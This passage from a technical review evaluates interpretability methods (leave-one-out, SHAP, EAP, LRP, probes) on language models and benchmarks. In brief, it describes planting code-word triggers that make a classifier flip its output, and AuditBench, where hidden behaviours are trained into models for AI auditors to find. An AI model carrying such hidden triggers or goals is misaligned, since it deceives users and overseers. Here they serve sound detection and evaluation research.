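Researchers can also write the relevant evidence into the text. Delaunay's artificial medical notes mix neutral sentences with sentences containing known warning signs, such as a blood pressure of 68/40. On notes the model classified correctly, leave-one-out did best, with 55.1% of its top words in the warning sentences, compared with 50.0% for LIME, 48.3% for KernelSHAP and 32.5% for a random ranking. Despite having the worst deletion scores, leave-one-out also agreed best with the words that people had highlighted in the sentence pairs.

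This reversal doesn't prove that leave-one-out was more faithful, because the key records which words should matter to a doctor. In one note, a woman who "presents to the emergency department" has been having a seizure for over five minutes. KernelSHAP gave "seizing" a score of 0.27 and "emergency" 0.22, while leave-one-out gave them 0.20 and 0.03. Under the key, a high score for "emergency" is a mistake. But the model classified fewer than two-thirds of such notes correctly, and it may well have been relying on that word.

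Delaunay's code-word rules provide a stricter test, because they change what the model does. One rule might tell the model to treat a routine note as urgent if it contains "velvet" or "cobalt". Only cases in which the model obeyed the rule counted. With a single code word, removing it lowered the probability of "urgent" from about 0.98 to below 0.01, which confirms that the key describes the model. The table shows what share of the code words each method ranked at the top:

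| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71.4% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Any of three | 64.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Both of two | 100% | 98.1% | 100% |

Each row covers only 22 to 28 evaluations, but the pattern is expected when inputs are redundant, because leave-one-out scores redundant words near 0 and other words can outrank them. The answer key counts every code word as correct, which suits a method that shares credit among them, as KernelSHAP does. The results support using KernelSHAP to list everything that could have triggered a decision, but someone who wants to know which single deletion would reverse the decision needs leave-one-out.

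### Networks with a known circuit

Testing explanations of a network's components requires a network whose inner workings are already known. Tracr provides such networks by compiling them from a written program, which determines the correct circuit. But Tracr also stores each of the program's variables in its own set of directions. Trained networks rarely separate variables this cleanly, so a method that succeeds on compiled networks may still fail on trained ones.

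For their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to perform the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. An explanation method scores every connection between the network's components. The method is then graded by the probability that a random connection inside the circuit scores higher than a random one outside it.

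*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.71 to 0.81 for five variants of edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections. A random ranking scored 0.44. These methods find real structure, but none recovers the circuit perfectly, even on a task that researchers have studied for years.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

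Most of the benchmark uses ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, whose true circuits nobody knows. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, and the final scores come from test data that participants can't see.

To score a circuit $C$, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt and computes

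$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −1 with everything replaced. A circuit that reaches 3 has $f = 4/5 = 0.8$. Another circuit might leave out components that work against the right answer, reach 5, and have $f = 6/5 = 1.2$.

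Whether 1.2 is better than 0.8 depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues report two numbers, each covering circuits of many sizes $k$:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 for circuits that behave exactly like the full model, including its weaknesses.

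In the original results, attribution methods did best at finding circuits, together with methods that learn by optimisation which connections to keep. The 2025 shared task then invited other teams to improve on them. The table gives CMD followed by CPR for selected methods:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
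| Exact patching of single connections | – / 2.30 | – / 1.21 | – / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (averages along the input path) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| EAP-IG with unstable connections removed | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 |

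The average combined three variants of EAP with a method that learns which connections to prune. Another team found that a connection's score can be positive on some samples of the data and negative on others, so they dropped connections with inconsistent signs. This helped in several cases, but it did worse on multiple choice with Llama 3.1 8B, where the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for plain EAP-IG. Scoring whole paths worked well on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen.

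On Qwen, exact patching has a lower CPR than EAP-IG, which only approximates patching. This can happen because exact patching tests connections one at a time while the benchmark tests them in groups, and a group's effect needn't equal the sum of its connections' individual effects. The two kinds of test can also rank methods differently. A version of EAP that replaces activations with averages beat EAP-IG on the network with the planted circuit (0.78 against 0.71) but had a far worse CMD on GPT-2 small (0.29 against 0.03).

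The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods locate a particular variable in a model, such as the continent in "Paris is on the continent of". Each method supplies a location and a way to translate activations into features. The benchmark then swaps the variable's value between two runs and checks whether the output changes as it should. DAS did best, while SAE features were no better than individual neurons.

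DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring, while SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations without reference to the task. The result still matters to anyone who wants to control a variable, and it agrees with the birth-year experiment, in which the direction that decoded best had no effect.

Arad and colleagues report that one team improved substantially on the earlier results by using low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. Nonlinear maps need extra scrutiny, even when they are tested on unseen data. Such testing protects against overfitting, but the toy network's map for "$x_1$ or $E$" was misleading even though it worked on every possible input.

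The shared task's report includes no circuit results from methods based on LRP or Shapley values, so the benchmark doesn't yet rank all four families. Researchers could submit a probe to the part about variables, but the benchmark would score it by the effect of swapping values along its direction, not by its accuracy.

A high score for a circuit also needs a control, because removing any large part of a model hurts its performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares removing a circuit with removing a random set of components with the same size and mix. On Boolean logic problems, the circuits contained largely the same components across examples, but removing them reduced performance only slightly more than removing the random set did.

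### Faithful to which interventions?

These tests reward different things, so a method can win one and lose another without contradiction. The definition of faithfulness by Madsen and colleagues makes the choice explicit, because it refers to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. If an intervention changes the logit by $\Delta \ell$ and the explanation predicted $\hat{\Delta}\ell$, they require

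$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

for every intervention in the family. They call this condition agreement. A second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the altered states.

Suppose the family for the toy network at (1,1) consists of removing $x_1$, removing $x_2$ and removing both. The largest error is 1 for the leave-one-out scores (0, 0) and ½ for the Shapley values (½, ½). The pair (⅓, ⅓) has an error of ⅓ on all three removals. No pair can have a smaller largest error, because the three errors always add up to at least 1. Neither method's scores are therefore the best predictions for someone who cares equally about all three removals.

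Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to classify the weaknesses of existing methods. Probes and SAE features fail on agreement because a property that can be read from a model's activations may have no effect on its output. Gradients fail when the change of interest is large. Perturbation methods such as SHAP fail on validity if the model never learned to handle missing words. They also note that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations, so some disagreement comes from the models and would remain even with a perfect method.

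Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for masking through its training. It also writes each logit as a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder $\rho$:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Removing a concept from this sum changes the logit by exactly $\phi_c(y)$, so agreement holds with $\xi = 0$. That guarantee covers only the model's last step, not how earlier layers computed whether a concept was present. A concept's name can also be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would still be exact, but a user would misunderstand what caused the output.

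An ordinary language model can nearly meet the validity condition without new training if the interventions swap one normal prompt for another, such as "Paris is in" for "Rome is in". Changes inside the network are harder to justify. For edits to concepts, Madsen and colleagues require only that values stay within the range observed in normal use or match values sampled in training. But two ordinary values can combine into an activation that no input produces, as in Grant and colleagues' disc example, so a validity test has to cover the whole activation.

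## Using the methods together

Researchers combine explanation methods in three ways. They can use one method to find candidate components and another to test them. They can use one method to explain the output of another, for instance to find which features raise a probe's score. They can also run several methods and treat agreement among them as support for the result.

### Proposing candidates and testing them

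Researchers can use a method that takes little compute to choose which components to test by intervention. For example, they can use RelP to select components for activation patching. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) uses this approach to find neurons that a multilingual model needs for one language but not for others.

They run LLaMA2-7B on many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and use AttnLRP to compute the relevance $R$ of every MLP neuron for each text. They then select neurons whose relevance has a high kurtosis in one language and a low one in the others:

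$$\text{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. If a neuron's relevance is 1 in half of the texts and 0 in the others, its kurtosis is 1. If its relevance is 1 in only 1% of texts and 0 in the others, its kurtosis is about 98. Kurtosis is an odd way to look for necessary neurons, because a neuron that contributed steadily to every Vietnamese text would score low.

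The selected neurons are only candidates until an intervention confirms them. Le and Li set their outputs to 0 and measure accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language. They compare the results with masking equally many random neurons, and with LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they are active in each language. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
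|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| CRANE, English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
| LAPE, English set | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese set | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese set | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| Random, for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
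| Random, for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

The last column is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the target language's drop in accuracy divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in another language, so 0.5 means the two drops are equal. Recall is the target language's drop as a fraction of its original accuracy.

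Le and Li write that CRANE "consistently" beats both alternatives, but its Chinese neuron set scores lower than random neurons and harms Vietnamese more than twice as much as it harms Chinese. The Vietnamese set lowers English accuracy by 10.6 points, almost as much as the English set does (11.0).

The composite score also hides that CRANE's advantage in English comes almost entirely from doing more damage rather than from selectivity. The precision of its English set is 0.55, compared with 0.53 for random neurons. Relevance therefore found neurons that matter to the model, which the activation-based method did not, but they mostly matter to all three languages.

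The best evidence for a language-specific set comes from a second model, the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. When Le and Li masked the same Vietnamese set there, Vietnamese accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, and no other language lost more than 2.9 points. But when GPT-4o graded open-ended answers from the original model, the Vietnamese set scored only 0.132 and the Chinese set 0.458, which reverses their order. The comparison with LAPE can't isolate the benefit of relevance, because LAPE also uses a different selection statistic. A fairer test would apply kurtosis to the activations.

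Interventions can improve a proposal as well as accept or reject it. Gradient estimates can pick neurons that do harm, so Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), by Ernst and colleagues, uses LRP-modified gradients only to choose a starting set. It then repeatedly runs the model with the current intervention, re-estimates the effects from that run, and adjusts which neurons it changes and by how much.

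On 12 tasks and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, changing 1 to 64 neurons was typically enough to make a model perform a task without examples, often as well as it did with ten examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that proposing a set of neurons and then refining it works for controlling a model. But the result comes from both steps together, and the refinement may have corrected a poor starting set.

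### Explaining a probe's score

A probe computes a score from an activation but doesn't show how the network produced that activation. Attribution methods can help because they can divide this score, like any other numerical output, among earlier components.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, do this with transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP block with a sum of learned features, of which only a few are active on any input:

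$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. If a linear probe reads the stream along a direction $\theta$, the feature directly adds $f_i\,(d_i \cdot \theta)$ to the probe's score. This is the first section's logit decomposition, with $\theta$ in place of the output column $u_w$. Features also influence later features, so the result is a graph of paths to the score. Palit and colleagues call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution.

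They applied it to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the logit of the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
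| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The middle rows confirm that the graphs identify features with real effects on their targets. The last row counts against Palit and colleagues' further conclusion that knowing and saying use separate circuits. Removing the shared features has the largest effect on both probe scores and, for truthfulness, also changes most of the predicted tokens. The separation in the middle rows is partly due to how the features were selected, since each set includes only features that matter to one target and not the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph left the truthfulness score practically unchanged.

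I find the features more useful than the separation because they show what the probes respond to. Palit and colleagues chose toxicity examples meant to separate hostile intent from surface keywords, yet the two strongest features for toxicity are in the first layer and respond to insults about intelligence and to expletives and slurs. The most informative sentiment feature is about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects that a text is a review. One feature for reasoning appears in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the simple factual ones, but it responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so the reasoning probe may partly detect a question format. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets would not show any of this.

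Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's accuracy at each layer from the shape of its graph, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in Gemma. They suggest using such shapes instead of a probe to check how well a model represents a concept. But building the graph requires the probe's direction, and anyone who has trained the probe can measure its accuracy directly.

An accurate explanation of a probe can be a bad explanation of the network. In the toy network, the least-squares probe for $x_2$ has weights $(0, 0, 1)$ on the second layer. At (1,1), with 0 as the baseline, the probe's Shapley values are 0 for $h_1$, 0 for $h_2$ and 1 for $h_3$. These values explain the probe perfectly, but the units' effects on the network's output are 2, −1 and 0.

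### When attribution methods agree

In that example, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give $(0, 0, 1)$. Their agreement doesn't show whether the network uses $h_3$, because all three explain the same probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement indicates causal importance in GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite the layer-7 activation as 32,768 features. They then trained a linear probe and a small neural-network (MLP) probe to predict a film review's sentiment from the features at its last token. Finally, they computed attributions for each probe's score and compared them with the effects of changing features inside GPT-2 on the model's own logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

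For the linear probe, the three attribution methods are the same formula, so their agreement is guaranteed. For the MLP probe they can differ, and their rankings of the features still correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. The next table shows how well each method predicted the effect of increasing a feature at the last token, as a rank correlation over 116 features:

| Probe | Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
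|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × change | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient × change | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| MLP | Size of the first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

Only the correlations of 0.256, 0.410, 0.279 and 0.278 remain significant after correction for the number of tests on each probe. SHAP values therefore correlated weakly with the size of an effect but not with its direction, while the linear probe's weights correlated weakly with direction but not with size. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random samples of 20 features, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction. But the average correlations in these samples were similar to those for all 116 features (0.264 for SHAP and size, 0.320 for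 probe weights and direction), so the associations may well be real but too weak to detect with 20 features.

SHAP's failure on direction has a simpler explanation than unfaithfulness, at least for the linear probe. A feature's SHAP value in one review is $w(x - \mu)$, where $w$ is its weight, $x$ its activation and $\mu$ its average over 100 background reviews. Suppose $w$ is 2 and the feature has an activation of 1 in 10% of reviews and 0 in the rest. Its SHAP value is 1.8 where it is active and −0.2 elsewhere, and the average over all reviews is

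$$0.1 \times 1.8 + 0.9 \times (-0.2) = 0$$

If the feature is active in 12 of the 100 background reviews, the average becomes $2 \times (0.10 - 0.12) = -0.04$, which is negative even though the feature always raises the probe's score. Xie and Al-Moubayed used signed averages of this kind, with both sets of reviews drawn from the same pool. The sign of such an average, unlike that of the weight $w$, depends largely on chance, so the average could not have predicted direction even if SHAP had described every review correctly.

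SHAP values for individual reviews avoid the averaging, and they predicted the direction of the effect better than the averages did, though still poorly. Among features active in a given review, they correlated with the direction at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the MLP, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averages. The averages predicted the size of the effect better with the MLP probe (0.37 against 0.08), and there was no clear difference with the linear one. An apparent advantage of individual values disappeared once inactive features were excluded, since removing a feature that is already at 0 has no effect.

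Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits whose effect on sentiment is known. In the first, they appended a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. SHAP distinguished features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen other features with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. In the second, they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, and the AUROC was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. But the inserted word was always at the end, next to the token where they measured the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. The difference in AUROC may therefore depend as much on the word's distance from that token as on the kind of edit.

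The study is a preprint on one small model, one layer, one SAE and one task. It also can't show whether the correlations with measured effects are weak because SHAP misdescribes the probe or because the probe uses different features from GPT-2. Neither explanation supports treating agreement between methods as confirmation. Methods that share a target, a baseline and a reliance on gradients can also share errors, so their agreement can't resolve the disagreement problem. Agreement between a prediction and the result of an intervention is much stronger support, because the result could have contradicted the prediction.

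### One behaviour, step by step

Palit and colleagues give an example of a prompt with a toxic quotation in a neutral frame: "The harassment report included: [insult]. The platform…". A model might continue this with "removed". Suppose we want to know whether the model recognises the insult and whether that recognition affects the continuation. We can use the logit of "removed" minus the logit of "praised" as the output.

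Begin with the input. Replace the insult with a harmless quotation, replace "harassment report" with "annual report", and run all four combinations. With invented numbers:

| Quotation | Report | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | Harassment | 5 |
| Insult | Annual | 4 |
| Harmless | Harassment | 4 |
| Harmless | Annual | 0 |

Each part has a leave-one-out effect of 1 and a Shapley value of 2.5, and their interaction is −3. These results would support the claim that the insult affects the output and that the word "harassment" can largely replace it. If swapping the quotation changed nothing in either frame, there would be no effect to explain, whatever a probe later found.

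The next step is to train a probe for toxicity on other prompts and apply it to the activation just before the continuation. If the probe works on insults absent from its training data, and beats both a probe trained on shuffled labels and a simple list of rude words, toxicity is decodable at that layer. This does not show whether the model uses that information.

The next step is to trace the probe's score back to its sources, either with a transcoder graph or by starting relevance propagation from the score instead of from a logit. This gives a list of features that supposedly produce the score. Removing them should lower it more than removing equally many random features of similar strength. If it doesn't, the list is wrong. Palit and colleagues' removals lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3, but none of their four conditions removed random features for comparison. Since their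 strongest features respond to rude words, another useful test is to put the same words in a dictionary definition. A high score there would mean that "toxicity" is the wrong name for what the probe measures.

Patching between the run with the insult and the run with the harmless quotation tests whether the model uses the information the probe reads. The patch swaps only the value along the probe's direction, and it is done both ways because "harassment" may compensate when the insult's contribution is missing. If the logit difference moves towards that of the other run, the model uses that information at this location. If it doesn't move, but swapping the whole activation has a large effect, the information the model uses lies elsewhere in the activation, as it did for the unpenalised birth-year probe.

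In Palit and colleagues' toxicity experiment, removing the features found only in the probe's graph never changed the predicted token. These features could still have a smaller effect on the prediction, since the logit difference could fall from 5 to 1 and leave "removed" as the top token. Measuring the logit difference would reveal such an effect.

The last step is to write down what the explanation predicts for new prompts before running them. For example, if the model relies on rude vocabulary, a politely worded threat should have little effect. The explanation is only useful if these predictions are more accurate than those of someone who has read the prompts but knows nothing about the model's internals.

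### Do auditors predict models better with these tools?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with AI agents instead of people. They first collected unexpected behaviours from language models and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

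An agent then saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Edits that shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points counted as true cases, and those that shifted it by at most 15 counted as false. Some agents could also query one of three tools that read the model's activations: SAE features with descriptions, a model trained to describe an activation in words, or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations.

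None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after attempts to improve the agents' instructions. The agents used the tools, but cases where the output helped were offset by cases where it misled them. The output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. The verbal descriptions included a causal relation for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

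This null result is consistent with the distinction between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses, since all three tools read activations without changing them. The result doesn't extend to patching. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because an agent could have used them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also tested each tool separately, so combining these tools with interventions might do better.

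*AuditBench* (2026) tests whether AI investigators can discover a hidden behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. In its experiments, tools with access to activations raised the investigators' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, averaged over five tools. On another group, the rate stayed at about 34%. The most successful tools needed only to send prompts and read answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes agents that can choose among probes, SAEs and causal tracing, but notes that activation oracles have given such agents no clear gains.

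These experiments are the closest to a fair test of practical benefit, but they used AI agents, so they don't show how much the tools would help human users. They also tested activation-reading tools in general rather than the four families in combination. The evidence for combinations comes from CRANE, DSI, Concept-Targeted Attribution and the SAE study, which used smaller models, with at most 8 billion parameters. None measured whether a user predicted a model's behavior or repaired the model better with the combination than with the best single method in it.

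### Fewer hallucinations with relevance

A more direct use is to improve the model itself. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to make models that answer questions about pictures or sounds rely less on the accompanying text. They found that AttnLRP assigns most of the relevance to the text, especially when the models describe something that isn't there. Their method is called LIME but is unrelated to the explanation method of that name.

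Before the model generates each token, the method computes the relevance of all input tokens. It then adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers over a few gradient steps, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term falls as relevance moves from the text to the picture or sound. The second term penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities. After the model chooses each token, the method discards the adjustments and starts again. The model's weights never change.

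The method raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In the model's captions, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 52.0% to 42.7%, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the picture (72.0%, down from 75.2%). The method also reduced hallucinations in other models, including ones that process sound.

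This makes relevance useful for changing the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the relevance scores were correct. V-ITI and MemVR, which adjust the model's internal representations without using relevance, reached 87.0% and 86.9% on the same questions. If pictures generally have too little influence on the model's answers, almost any procedure that increases that influence will help, even one guided by inaccurate scores.

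Allouche and Keshet also report that the share of the picture's relevance falling inside the outline of the object in question rose from 0.27 to 0.35. But they measured this with LRP, the same method whose scores they were optimising. The adjusted model may rely more on the object, or its new keys and values may only produce better-looking relevance scores. Measuring how much the answer changes when the object is covered, before and after the adjustment, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Running the same optimisation with attention weights or gradient times input in place of LRP would test whether relevance in particular is responsible for the gain.
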